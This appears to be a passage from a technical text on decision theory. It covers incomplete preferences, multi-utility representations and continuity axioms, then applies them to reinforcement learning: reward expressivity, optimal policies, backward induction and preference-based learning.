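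Two utility functions are enough to represent dominance on three outcomes. One assigns (0, 0, 1) to *worst*, *middle* and *best*, so its expected value is the chance of *best*. The other assigns (0, 1, 1), so its expected value is the chance of *middle* or better.

The functions (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) give A the values 0.5 and 0.8, B the values 0.3 and 0.9, and C the values 0.5 and 0.9, respectively. They rank A and B in opposite orders, so A and B are incomparable. Both rank C at least as high as A, and (0, 1, 1) ranks it higher, so C ≻ A. Similarly, C ≻ B. Two lotteries are equivalent only if every function gives them equal values. Neither function is an Aumann utility, because (0, 0, 1) gives C and A the same value and (0, 1, 1) gives C and B the same value.

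Any function (0, x, 1), with x between 0 and 1, is a weighted average of these two. If both rank L at least as high as M, so does every such average, so adding the averages to the set doesn't change the preorder. We can therefore describe dominance as agreement among the functions for all x from 0 to 1.

An agent with more settled preferences has a narrower range, and if its preferences are total, the range is the single number that the earlier interview about *middle* was designed to find. An agent with a range of 0.4 to 0.6 prefers *middle* to a 0.3 chance of *best*, prefers a 0.7 chance of *best* to *middle*, and doesn't rank *middle* against a 0.5 chance. It also prefers A to B, because A has a higher expected utility than B whenever x is below 2/3. An agent with a range of 0.5 to 0.8 doesn't rank A against B.

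With more outcomes, two numbers are no longer enough. If there are two outcomes between *worst* and *best*, their possible utilities form a region of a square instead of a range on a line. If that region is a disc, no finite set of functions yields the same preferences, so, as Evren notes, the set may have to be infinite even when there are finitely many outcomes.

### How independence leads to a set of functions

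Agreement among utility functions always gives a preorder that satisfies two-way independence, because each function's own ranking does. The converse also requires continuity, and its proof is geometric.

Under two-way independence, a preference between two lotteries depends only on the difference between them. Suppose that L ≽ M and L′ − M′ = L − M. Mixing L and M equally with M′ gives ½L + ½M′ ≽ ½M + ½M′. Because the differences are equal, ½L + ½M′ is the same lottery as ½L′ + ½M. So ½L′ + ½M ≽ ½M′ + ½M, and dropping M from both sides gives L′ ≽ M′.

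We can therefore describe each preference as a shift of probability that the agent accepts. For instance, the difference C − A = (−0.1, 0.1, 0) shifts 0.1 from *worst* to *middle*. An agent that accepts two shifts also accepts their sum and any positive multiple of either, so the acceptable shifts form a *convex cone*. Continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary.

For any shift outside such a cone, there is a linear function that is negative for that shift and never negative inside the cone. A linear function multiplies the change in each outcome's probability by a fixed number and adds the results, so those fixed numbers are utilities. For example, the shift B − A = (−0.1, 0.3, −0.2) is outside the cone for dominance because the function (0, 0, 1) gives it the value −0.2. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) proves a theorem of this kind for lotteries whose prizes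 may also depend on uncertain events.

The cone also shows which preferences follow from others. Suppose an agent tells us only that *best* is at least as good as *worst*, and that a 0.6 chance of *best*, with *worst* otherwise, is at least as good as *middle*. By the second statement, the agent accepts the shift (0.4, −1, 0.6). Getting from B to A requires the shift (0.1, −0.3, 0.2). Multiplying the accepted shift by 0.3 gives (0.12, −0.3, 0.18), and moving another 0.02 from *worst* to *best* gives the required shift. The agent is therefore committed to A ≽ B, although it never mentioned either lottery.

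Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, applies similar geometry to preferences among options, without lotteries. He treats each preference as an acceptable trade and collects all the utility functions that give no acceptable trade a negative value. If there are finitely many options, these functions agree on exactly the preferences that follow from the original ones by transitivity, and checking a comparison is a linear programming problem. Without lotteries, new preferences can follow only by transitivity, so a derivation like the one for A and B isn't available.

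The geometric argument relies on dropping M from both sides, which one-way independence doesn't permit. Sauro (2017), in *On the hierarchical nature of partial preferences over lotteries*, compares six sets of axioms that are equivalent for total preferences, and shows that some are more restrictive than others when preferences may have gaps. For example, suppose an agent ranks lotteries over *worst* and *best* by the chance of *best*, except that it can't compare getting *best* for certain with any other lottery. Mixing preserves all its preferences, weak and strict. It can't compare getting *best* for certain with a 0.5 chance of *best*, but if we mix each equally with *worst*, the chances become 0.5 and 0.25, and it prefers the 0.5 chance. No total preorder could combine these features, and no set of utility functions represents this agent's preferences.

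### Existence and uniqueness

*Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) proves the standard existence theorem. The theorem applies when the outcomes form a *compact metric space*, such as any finite set or all sums of money from $0 to $1 million. A relation on the lotteries then has a multi-utility representation by continuous functions if and only if it is a preorder, satisfies two-way independence and is *closed*. A relation is closed if, whenever Lₙ ≽ Mₙ for every n and the two sequences converge to L and M, it also holds that L ≽ M.

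A set of utility functions representing a preorder is unique in a looser sense than a single utility function is. *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) gives the condition that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they become identical after all positive multiples, constants, weighted averages and limits are added to each. For example, the pair (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) represents the same preferences as the set of all functions (0, x, 1) with x strictly between 0 and 1, because the pair are limits of those functions.

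Closedness is a strong assumption when there are infinitely many outcomes. A weaker one, *mixture continuity*, requires that if mixing every amount of L into M, however small, gives a lottery strictly better than N, then M is at least as good as N. Every preorder with a multi-utility representation satisfies mixture continuity. Dubra and colleagues noted that it is enough for such a representation when there are finitely many outcomes, but left open whether it is enough in general.

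McCarthy and colleagues show that two-way independence and mixture continuity don't always guarantee a representation. They do when the *dimension* of the set of lotteries, which is n − 1 for n outcomes, is finite or countably infinite. But in every uncountable dimension, some preorder satisfies both conditions and has no representation. Lotteries over a continuous range of money have uncountable dimension, so mixture continuity can't replace closedness in the theorem of Dubra and colleagues.

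They also found an extra condition that makes mixture continuity sufficient in any dimension. Say that the preference L ≽ M *weakly dominates* the preference S ≽ T if, for some p strictly between 0 and 1, pL + (1-p)T ≽ pM + (1-p)S. A large enough chance of getting L instead of M then compensates for the remaining chance of getting T instead of S. *Countable domination* requires a countable list of preferences such that, for each preference the agent has, some preference on the list weakly dominates it. This limits how many incommensurable scales of importance there can be, but it isn't necessary for a representation. Suppose each option has scores on uncountably many measures, with only finitely many nonzero scores, and one option is at least as good as another when none of its scores is lower. Countable domination fails, yet the scores themselves provide a representation.

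Leonetti studies lotteries that give positive probability to only finitely many outcomes, and replaces mixture continuity with a stronger condition on convergent sequences. The theorem still holds if the set of possible outcomes is finite or countable, and still fails if it is uncountable. This doesn't contradict Dubra and colleagues, because more sequences converge under their definition, which makes their closedness condition stronger.

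### What the functions can stand for

Leonetti mentions several interpretations of the set of utility functions. A person who is unsure about her future tastes or attitude to risk may have one function for each possibility. A group may rank one lottery above another only when all its members agree. Someone buying a car may have separate functions for price, fuel efficiency, safety and style. If "better" is vague, the functions can represent the acceptable ways of making it precise. When the probabilities of events are unknown, the incompleteness may come from beliefs instead, and Nau describes representations that use a set of probability distributions, a set of utility functions or both.

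A preorder doesn't determine how many people or aims produced it. If two people have the utility functions (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) over three outcomes, adding a third person with (0, 0.5, 1) doesn't change the group's unanimous preferences. So the fact that a set of utility functions can represent an agent's incomplete preferences is only weak evidence that the agent has separate parts.

How we interpret the set of utility functions affects what the agent may choose. Suppose the functions (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) belong to two members of a committee choosing between A and C. One member is indifferent and the other prefers C, so the committee takes C. But if the functions represent two moods of one person, and she chooses according to her current mood, she may take A in the first mood even though C ≻ A. Evren contrasts representations like that of Dubra and colleagues, which resemble a coalition,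 with his own, in which every function is an Aumann utility and corresponds to choices the agent might actually make.

Leonetti also proves a representation that doesn't require unanimity. Any reflexive relation satisfying two-way independence, transitive or not, comes from a family of sets of utility functions, where L ≽ M holds when each set contains at least one function that ranks L at least as high as M. For example, if the family consists of the three possible pairs of three functions, L ≽ M holds exactly when at least two of the functions rank L at least as high as M, which is majority rule. Majority rule can produce cycles, as it did for the academic adviser, so dropping transitivity admits agents whose preferences follow the majority of their utility functions.

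### Extending a preorder to a total one

*Szpilrajn's theorem* guarantees that every preorder has a total extension, which is a total preorder that keeps all its weak and strict preferences. For finitely many lotteries, we can build one by repeatedly taking an incomparable pair, adding a preference for one over the other, and adding whatever transitivity then requires, until no incomparable pairs remain. This never reverses or weakens an existing strict preference. Suppose we add A ≽ B and transitivity then requires Y ≽ X, although X ≻ Y. That can happen only if Y ≽ A and B ≽ X. But then B ≽ X ≽ Y ≽ A, so we would already have had B ≽ A, and A and B wouldn't have been incomparable.

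The theorem doesn't determine which preferences to add. Dominance on A, B and C has three total extensions. All three rank C first, followed by A above B, B above A, or A and B as equals. Each therefore adds a comparison of A and B that the agent doesn't accept. An adviser who used one of them to choose for the agent would be acting on the adviser's own decision about how A and B compare. The agent holds only the comparisons shared by all three extensions, which make up the original preorder. Aryal notes that every preorder can be recovered from its total extensions in this way.

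An extension can also violate independence. Suppose we score each lottery by the square of its chance of *best* plus the square of its chance of *middle* or better. This extends dominance, because raising either chance raises the score. A scores 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89 and B scores 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90, so B ranks higher. If we mix each equally with a certain *best*, A's mixture scores about 1.37 and B's about 1.33, so the order reverses. However, a preorder that satisfies two-way independence has a total extension that also satisfies it. If an Aumann utility exists, it provides such an extension. Otherwise, the extension may need a list of utilities compared in dictionary order, because some total rankings can't be represented by a single real-valued score.

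### When continuity forces totality

The break-even condition usually rules out incomparable lotteries, even when totality isn't assumed. Suppose every outcome lies between *worst* and *best*, with *best* strictly better than *worst*. As in the proof of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, the condition and two-way independence then make every lottery equivalent to a gamble between those two, and the agent can compare such gambles by their chances of *best*. Sauro likewise finds that some axioms can reintroduce totality indirectly, depending on which preferences a user states.

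Theories of incomplete preference therefore need other forms of continuity. One is mixture continuity, under which weak preferences are preserved in the limit. Another is the *Archimedean condition*, under which a strict preference L ≻ M remains strict when a small enough amount of any third lottery is mixed into L or M. An expected utility ranking satisfies both.

Dominance satisfies mixture continuity but violates the Archimedean condition. C is strictly better than A, but 0.99C + 0.01*worst* has expected values of 0.495 and 0.891 under the two functions, while A has 0.5 and 0.8. The mixture is lower on the first and higher on the second, so it is incomparable with A. A smaller chance of *worst* gives the same result, because C and A have the same chance of *best* and any chance of *worst* lowers the mixture's.

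An incomplete preorder can satisfy both conditions only if it contains no strict preferences. As Galaabaatar and colleagues recount, David Schmeidler proved a general version of this result in 1971, and Juan Dubra applied it in 2011 to lotteries over finitely many prizes, assuming independence. Galaabaatar and colleagues show that the result holds without independence and with a weaker form of transitivity.

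If full transitivity is assumed, the proof has two steps, each following a path of mixtures as a probability p rises from 0 to 1.

1. Suppose L ≻ M, and take any lottery N. Then L ≻ N or N ≻ M. To see this, move from L to N through the mixtures (1-p)L + pN, and call p *good* if the mixture is strictly worse than L or strictly better than M. At p = 0 the mixture is L, so 0 is good. By the Archimedean condition, values close enough to a good value are also good. Replacing "strictly" with "weakly" doesn't change which values are good, since a mixture equivalent to L is strictly better than M, and one equivalent to M is strictly worse than L. By mixture continuity, a limit of good values is therefore good. If the good values starting at 0 stopped before 1, the stopping point would be good, and so would slightly larger values. They can't stop, so p = 1 is good, and there the mixture is N.
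2. Now suppose that N and K are incomparable. By step 1, L ≻ N or N ≻ M. Take the case L ≻ N. Applying step 1 to this preference gives L ≻ K or K ≻ N, and the latter is impossible, so L is strictly better than both N and K. Move from L to N again, and call p good if the mixture is strictly better than both. Replacing "strictly" with "weakly" again makes no difference, because a mixture equivalent to one of them and at least as good as the other would make N and K comparable. So p = 1 is good by the same reasoning. But there the mixture is N, which isn't strictly better than itself. The case N ≻ M works the same way from below.

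Every theory that allows both gaps and strict preferences must therefore drop one of the two conditions. Dubra and colleagues drop the Archimedean condition, as Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells did in an earlier theory. Galaabaatar and colleagues call the resulting preferences *fragile*, because arbitrarily small changes can turn a strict preference into incomparability. Evren drops the condition that weak preference is closed. He places Truman Bewley, Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, and Galaabaatar and Karni in the same tradition, which requires strict preferences to persist under small changes. Aumann's 1962 condition was weaker than both conditions.

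The utility functions (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) illustrate both kinds of theory. Under dominance, L ≽ M requires each function to give L at least as high a value as M. A stricter rule sets L ≻ M only if both functions give L a higher value, and L ∼ M only if both give L and M equal values.

| Compared with A | Dominance | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99C + 0.01*worst* | incomparable | incomparable |
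| C | strictly better | incomparable |
| 0.99C + 0.01*best* | strictly better | strictly better |

The stricter rule satisfies the Archimedean condition because two strict inequalities still hold after small changes. But it violates mixture continuity. C is incomparable with A, but mixing any amount of *best* into C gives a lottery strictly better than A. Galaabaatar and colleagues call preferences *flimsy* when arbitrarily small changes can make an incomparable pair comparable.

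Aumann found the two kinds of continuity equally plausible. Galaabaatar and colleagues add that no observation could refute either of them, which makes it more surprising that together they rule out gaps. For an agent guided by dominance, giving up the Archimedean condition seems the better choice. The mixture 0.99C + 0.01*worst* offers a smaller chance of *best* than A does, so the agent can reasonably stop preferring it to A. The stricter rule doesn't rank C above A, even though C differs from A only by moving probability from *worst* to *middle*. That rule makes more sense when the probabilities are rough estimates, because it keeps only preferences that a small enough error wouldn't overturn.

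Evren prefers open strict preferences for a practical reason. Under his representation, if the agent can mix any lotteries on a menu, a lottery is maximal exactly when it has the highest expected utility under some function in the set. Under dominance, this test can select a lottery that isn't maximal or miss one that is. For example, maximising (0, 0, 1) over A, C and their mixtures may select A, which isn't maximal. Keeping only the functions (0, x, 1) with x strictly between 0 and 1 avoids that mistake but can miss maximal lotteries. If we plot each lottery's two chances as a point and the menu forms a disc, the point with the largest chance of *best* is maximal, but every remaining function selects a different point.

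## Stating an agent's goal as a preference relation

The outcomes in the earlier examples were prizes, treatments or scores that arrived all at once, but a robot or a chess program acts many times and observes something after each action. To apply the theory to such an agent, we can treat the full record of what it observes and does during a run as a single outcome. Its goal is then a preference relation on lotteries over these records.

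The idea comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect *reward*, a number it receives after each step. In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which is that whatever people mean by a goal can be described well as maximising the expected sum of rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. Bowling and colleagues take a goal to be a preference relation and work out which relations a reward can reproduce.

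### Histories, environments and policies

A *history* is a sequence of observations and actions, such as "door shut, wait, door open, go through". An *environment* gives the probability of each next observation, and a *policy* gives the probability of each next action, given all the earlier observations and actions. An environment and a policy together produce a lottery over histories, in which the probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

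Suppose a door is shut with probability 0.3 when a robot arrives. Under its policy, the robot waits at a shut door with probability 0.8 and always goes through an open one. If it waits, the door opens with probability 0.5. The history above then has probability 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.12. In a building where a shut door never opens, that history has probability 0 under every policy.

The goal does not refer to the environment. It covers lotteries over all histories, including those that no policy could bring about, and the environment limits which lotteries the agent can produce. A designer can therefore move the robot to another building without restating its goal. In either building, one policy is at least as good as another if the lottery it produces is at least as good.

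Runs with no fixed end need a further rule. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, its lottery over histories of each length is at least as good. This rule can leave two policies unranked even when the relation on lotteries is total. Suppose an agent wants as many coins as possible. One policy collects a coin at steps 1, 4, 5, 8, 9 and so on, and another at steps 2, 3, 6, 7, 10 and so on. The first policy is a coin ahead after step 1, level after step 2, a coin behind after step 3 and level again after step 4, and the pattern repeats forever. Neither policy stays at least as good as the other from any point onwards, so the agent has a total preorder on lotteries but a preorder on policies that is not total. Bowling and colleagues present their rule as one simple way of handling endless runs and cite others.

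Colaço Carr and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the number of steps. Their *Direct Preference Process* consists of finite sets of observations and actions, a number of steps T, an environment, and a relation on lotteries over full histories, which have length T. They designed it for systems that learn from people's comparisons, such as raters' judgments of which of two conversations with a language model went better. In that case, the user's messages are the observations and the model's replies are the actions. The Direct Preference Process does not assume that a reward lies behind the raters' comparisons, or that the next observation depends only on the current state and action. Earlier guarantees that such learning problems have solutions relied on both assumptions.

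### Ranking policies directly

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a designer, Alice, who states a task for a learning agent, Bob, in terms of behaviour. She can list the policies she finds acceptable, or give a partial order over either policies or histories of a fixed length. She then looks for a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step, that would lead Bob to do what she wants. For each way of stating a task, Abel and colleagues found a task and an environment for which no Markov reward works.

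One of their examples has a left state and a right state. Bob starts on the left, and if he takes action 2 there, he never reaches the right. Alice accepts only the policy that takes action 2 on the left and action 1 on the right, so she rejects the policy that takes action 2 in both states. Both policies keep Bob on the left, so they produce the same lottery over histories. Since ≽ is reflexive, that lottery is at least as good as itself, and anyone who ranks policies by their lotteries must treat the two policies as equivalent. Alice's task therefore isn't a goal in the sense of Bowling and colleagues.

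In another example, Bob visits two states in turn, and Alice accepts only the two policies that take different actions in the two states. A Markov reward assigns a number to each action in each state, so the values of the two acceptable policies have the same sum as the values of the two unacceptable ones. Suppose both acceptable policies are optimal and have value v. The values of the other two then sum to 2v, and neither can exceed v, so both equal v. Any Markov reward that makes Alice's chosen policies optimal therefore makes all four optimal. Here, however, the policies produce different lotteries, and a relation on lotteries over histories can rank histories with two different actions above the rest. The only obstacle is that a Markov reward can't depend on earlier actions. For the same reason, it can't express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

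Such tasks also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every environment, some of the sets had no suitable Markov reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the policies in a set became less alike.

Ranking policies directly lets a designer draw finer distinctions, but it ties the goal to one environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them, so Alice has to know which environment Bob will be in. Bowling and colleagues also object that an agent whose goal is defined by behaviour has little to work out, because it only has to carry out the policy that defines the goal. This objection is fair when the goal names one policy,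 but it has less force when the goal orders many policies, since Bob may still have to find out which of them he can learn to follow.

### The agent's goal and the designer's goal

Bowling and colleagues call a goal *subjective* if the agent could compute the reward from its own observations, and *objective* if the reward has to come from an outside observer. For an objective goal, the preference relation compares lotteries over histories of what the designer observes, rather than what the agent observes. For example, if a cleaning robot can't see under the sofa but its owner can, the owner may prefer one of two runs that look the same to the robot. The results about which relations a reward can express still hold with the owner's histories in place of the robot's, but the robot can't tell from its own observations how well it is doing.

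A designer who learns the goal from somebody's choices has a further problem, because choices also depend on beliefs. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) describe a person who wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly and compares two short clips of its movements. In clip A the robot takes one step and heads for the left edge, and in clip B it takes two steps. She prefers A if she thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right near the treasure. She prefers B if she thinks the left edge is a dead end. Her goal is the same in both cases. If she prefers A because she wrongly thinks the grid wraps around, a designer who assumes she knows how the grid works may conclude that she wants the robot at the left edge.

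They solve this by scoring each clip as the reward collected in it plus a number for its final state, which represents how well the person expects the run to continue. They assume that some Markov reward expresses her goal, that she judges each clip by the future she imagines following it, and that in this imagined future the clip has no lasting effect on how often each state occurs. Under these assumptions, scores of this form explain her choices, and any reward that explains them in this way also expresses her goal, even if her beliefs are false. The result shows how to separate a goal from beliefs, but it assumes that a reward can express the goal.

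### An optimal policy, and a total preorder without one

A history is *attainable* if some policy gives it positive probability in the environment. After an attainable history h, each policy produces a lottery over full histories that begin with h. Colaço Carr and colleagues call a policy *optimal* if, after every attainable history, its lottery is at least as good as any other policy's. The full histories include the steps already taken, so the agent's past may affect what is best.

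A total preorder doesn't guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove this with an example that has two observations, two actions and two steps. We can picture it as a lamp and a button. The lamp starts green, and the agent either presses the button or leaves it alone. The lamp then turns green or red with equal probability, whatever the agent did, and the agent again presses the button or leaves it alone. A final observation follows but doesn't affect the argument.

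The agent scores a lottery by its expected number of presses if every possible history in it begins "green, leave, green", and by minus that number otherwise. Ranking lotteries by this score gives a total preorder. The table shows the four plans that leave the button alone at first.

| Second action | Score at the start | Score after "green, leave, green" |
|---|---|---|
| never press | 0 | 0 |
| press only if green | −0.5 | 1 |
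| press only if red | −0.5 | 0 |
| always press | −1 | 1 |

At the start, the lamp may still turn red, so no policy's lottery consists only of histories that begin "green, leave, green". Any chance of a press therefore brings a policy's score below 0, so a policy that is best at the start never presses. Once the lamp has turned green, every remaining possible history begins "green, leave, green", so presses raise the score. Pressing now scores 1, and leaving the button alone scores 0. A policy that is best at the start is no longer best after one observation, so no policy is optimal.

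The agent's preferences violate one-way independence. It prefers "green, leave, green, press, green", which scores 1, to the same history with "leave" in place of "press", which scores 0. Mixing each history 50–50 with "green, leave, red, leave, green" changes the scores to −0.5 and 0 respectively, which reverses the preference.

This agent is artificial, but a familiar kind of caution leads to the same result. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that maximises its mean total reward minus a penalty for variance. It first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the penalty is three times the variance. At the start, the best plan is to choose the opposite of the first reward, which guarantees a total of 1 and scores 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, and scores 0.75. But if the first reward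 is 1, choosing 1 again guarantees a total of 2, while following the plan guarantees a total of 1. The agent then prefers to abandon its plan, so it has no optimal policy either.

Bowling and colleagues trace the difficulty to the agent's need to remember the first reward, and note that including it in the state description helps. A reward that uses this memory can make the opposite-choosing plan optimal. But that reward still can't reproduce the agent's preferences, because a penalty for variance violates independence however much the agent remembers.

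Someone who thinks agents should stick to their plans may reply that a policy only needs to be best at the start, which would make "never press" optimal in the lamp example. But when agents can randomise, a total preorder doesn't guarantee that any policy is best at the start. Suppose an agent with a single decision prefers a higher chance of pressing the button as long as the chance is below 1, and considers a chance of 1 as bad as a chance of 0. For every chance below 1 there is a higher one, so no policy is best.

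### Backward induction

Suppose that ≽, restricted to lotteries over attainable full histories, is a total preorder that satisfies one-way independence. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that there is then an optimal policy that is *deterministic*, meaning that it never randomises.

The proof relies on a replacement rule. If we replace each part of a mixture with something at least as good, the new mixture is at least as good as the old one. For two parts, suppose K ≽ L and M ≽ N. One-way independence gives pK + (1-p)M ≽ pL + (1-p)M, since only the first part differs. It also gives pL + (1-p)M ≽ pL + (1-p)N, since only the second part differs. By transitivity, pK + (1-p)M ≽ pL + (1-p)N. With more parts, we replace them one at a time.

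We build the policy from the end of the run to the beginning:

1. Take any attainable history after which the agent has one action left. Each action leads to a lottery over full histories. There are finitely many actions, so by totality and transitivity one of these lotteries is at least as good as all the others. Let the policy choose an action that leads to it.
2. Go back one step. The later choices are now fixed, so each action again leads to a definite lottery over full histories. Choose a best action in the same way.
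3. Continue until the first action.

Let π be this policy and let σ be any other policy, which may randomise. We again work backwards to show that π is at least as good as σ after every attainable history.

1. After a full history, there is nothing left to choose. Both policies give that history for certain, and it is at least as good as itself by reflexivity.
2. Suppose π is at least as good as σ after every attainable history with k actions left, and let h be one with k + 1 actions left. Under σ, the agent picks an action, the environment supplies an observation, and the agent continues with σ. Let it continue with π instead. Whichever action and observation occurred, the rest of the run is now at least as good, so by the replacement rule the whole lottery is at least as good.
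3. The agent now differs from π only in its action at h. Replace each action that σ might pick with the action that π picks. By the construction of π, each replacement leads to a lottery at least as good as before, so by the replacement rule the whole lottery is again at least as good.
4. The result is exactly the lottery that π produces after h. By transitivity, it is at least as good as the one that σ produces.

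The argument applies with one action left, then with two, and so on back to the start, so π is optimal. The next table shows where the argument uses each property. For each property, it also gives a goal that lacks only that property and may have no optimal policy.

| Property | Where the proof uses it | Goal without it |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | finding a best action; joining replacements together | majority rule among three utility functions |
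| Totality | finding a best action | stochastic dominance |
| One-way independence | making each replacement | the lamp and the button |

Majority rule among three utility functions is total and satisfies two-way independence, but it can produce a cycle. If three actions lead to different outcomes in a three-outcome cycle, each action is worse than one of the others, so none is best. Stochastic dominance also satisfies two-way independence, but it leaves A = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and B = (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) incomparable. If the only two actions lead to A and B, neither is best.

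The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for an optimal policy to exist. Suppose an agent has one prize to give to Ann or Bob, and it wants their chances to be as equal as possible. The agent is indifferent between giving the prize to Ann and giving it to Bob. Mixing the first option equally with "Bob gets it" gives each person an even chance, which the agent considers ideal. Mixing the second option in the same way still gives Bob the prize for certain, which the agent considers worse. One-way independence therefore fails. The agent still has an optimal policy, which is to give each person the prize with equal probability, but no deterministic policy is optimal.

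The second part of the theorem gives a simpler test for optimality, which uses one-time changes to a policy. In a one-time change, the agent takes a different action once and then returns to the policy. The policy is optimal if, after every attainable history, its lottery is at least as good as the lottery from every such change. We don't have to compare it with every other policy, because the proof rules out larger changes by combining one-time changes.

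Under one-way independence alone, an optimal policy can take actions that are not themselves best. For example, an agent that ranks lotteries by the best outcome they make possible has a total preorder that satisfies one-way independence. Suppose one action leads to *best* and another to *worst*. A policy that takes the second action 99% of the time is optimal for this agent, because *best* remains possible. This contradicts the claim by Colaço Carr and colleagues that every action an optimal policy might take is itself a best action. Two-way independence would make the claim true, because mixing something strictly worse into a lottery would then make the lottery strictly worse.

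### What a reward needs beyond this

The theorem doesn't use the break-even condition or the second direction of two-way independence, but a reward can express an agent's goal only if both hold. An agent can therefore have an optimal policy even though no reward expresses its goal. Colaço Carr and colleagues give two examples, the tie-breaking agent and the agent with an unacceptable risk (if its constant β is negative).

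To *express* a goal, a reward has to reproduce the agent's whole ranking of lotteries. Finding a reward that produces the same behaviour in one environment is much easier. Suppose both scores of a tie-breaking agent lie between 0 and 1, and that whenever two deterministic policies differ in their average first score after some history, they differ by at least 0.01. If we reward the first score plus 0.005 times the second, the second score can never outweigh a difference in the first, so the optimal policies stay the same. In another environment the differences may be smaller, and 0.005 may be too large. No single multiplier works for every environment, which matters to a designer who doesn't know where the agent will act.

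Any deterministic policy is optimal for some reward if the reward may depend on the whole history. The designer can give one point of reward each time the agent takes the policy's action. But to do this, the designer must already know the right policy, which training is usually meant to find.

When a reward does express the goal, backward induction turns into a standard calculation. Let V(h) be the expected total reward from history h onwards, r(h) the reward at h, and ρ(o|h, a) the probability of observation o after action a. A policy is optimal exactly when, for every attainable history before the last step,

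V(h) = r(h) + maxₐ Σₒ ρ(o|h, a) V(h, a, o).

This is Bellman's equation. When we compare lotteries by expected reward, it is a special case of the test with one-time changes.

Suppose an agent can stop and get *middle*, or continue and see the result of a fair coin flip. On heads it chooses between A and B, and on tails between C = (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) and *middle*. If *worst*, *middle* and *best* have utilities 0, 0.5 and 1, it chooses A on heads (0.65 against 0.60) and C on tails (0.70 against 0.50). Continuing therefore has an expected utility of 0.675, against 0.5 for stopping, so the agent continues. An agent without utilities can follow the same steps by comparing A with B, then C with *middle*, and finally *middle* with an even mixture of the two lotteries it chose.

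The conditions of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem are sufficient for a reward that may depend on the whole history. Under them, every history h has a utility u(h). Bowling and colleagues set the reward for each step equal to the utility of the history after that step minus the utility before it. The intermediate utilities cancel in the sum, so the total reward is the utility of the final history minus that of the empty one. Computing such a reward generally requires a complete memory of the run.

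A Markov reward needs one more axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call *temporal γ-indifference*. For each possible step t, there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that putting t before two lotteries multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between them by γ(t). We can state this without utilities by using the earlier formula for comparing strengths of preference. The agent's preferences satisfy this axiom and the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions if and only if they can be represented by a utility function u for which the utility of t followed by h is r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where r(t) is the reward for the step alone. If γ is always 1, the rewards add up, and if γ is a smaller constant, later rewards count for less. Alice's task of taking different actions in two states violates the axiom, because her preference about the second action reverses when the first action changes,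 and no γ(t) between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach a similar result from the condition that an agent can ignore its past when comparing futures. This condition allows multipliers above 1, so they add a stronger condition, additivity, to obtain a plain sum of rewards.

Even a Markov reward can lead to preferences without a break-even point if the run never ends. Marklund and Van Roy compare endless runs first by average reward per step and then, if the averages are equal, by how far the totals differ in the long run. Suppose the possible outcomes are a coin at every step, five coins in total, and no coins. Any positive chance of a coin at every step, with no coins otherwise, is better than five coins for certain, but a zero chance is worse, so no probability makes the two equally good. Bowling and colleagues avoid this problem because their axioms concern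 only finite histories.

An agent may also be unable to remember its full history. Colaço Carr and colleagues model this by letting the agent retain only some *feature* of the history, such as the last few observations and actions. They assume that the feature determines the probabilities of the next observation and, once that observation arrives, the next feature. They also assume that the goal depends only on how often each combination of feature and action occurs, perhaps with different weights for different times. If the agent's preferences over these frequencies form a total preorder with one-way independence, then some optimal policy uses only the feature, and again no reward is required.

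*Beyond Scalar Rewards*, from 2025, replaces the single reward with a list of rewards compared in dictionary order. Such a list can express sequential goals that lack a break-even point, including the tie-breaking agent's. It can't express the goal of an animal that has to gather food while keeping its average risk within a limit, because limits on an average violate one-way independence. Backward induction may also fail for such a goal.

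### Must a goal be a relation on outcomes?

A preference relation can represent the many goals that seem to concern how an agent acts rather than what results, because histories include the agent's actions. For example, a person may want an assistant that never lies, whatever the consequences. The relation can then rank every history that contains a lie below every history that doesn't. The relation also applies to lotteries, so it can represent the wish to give Ann and Bob equal chances of the prize, which isn't a preference about who gets it.

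Abel and colleagues mention other ways to state a task, such as a description in ordinary language or a logical formula that each history either satisfies or doesn't. A formula divides histories into two classes, so it ranks histories but not lotteries. If no policy is certain to satisfy the formula, the designer still has to decide how to compare different chances of satisfying it. The obvious choice is to rank lotteries by their probability of success, which gives a total preorder that expected utility can represent. So these methods seem to be convenient ways to write down part of a preference relation rather than replacements for one.

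A harder case is a goal about what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Suppose a factory owner wants a robot that would stop if somebody stepped in front of it, but the robot works in a sealed room, so nobody ever can. A robot that would stop and a robot that wouldn't produce the same lottery, so the owner's preference relation must treat them as equivalent. The same thing happened in the example with the unreachable state, but here the owner's preference looks sensible.

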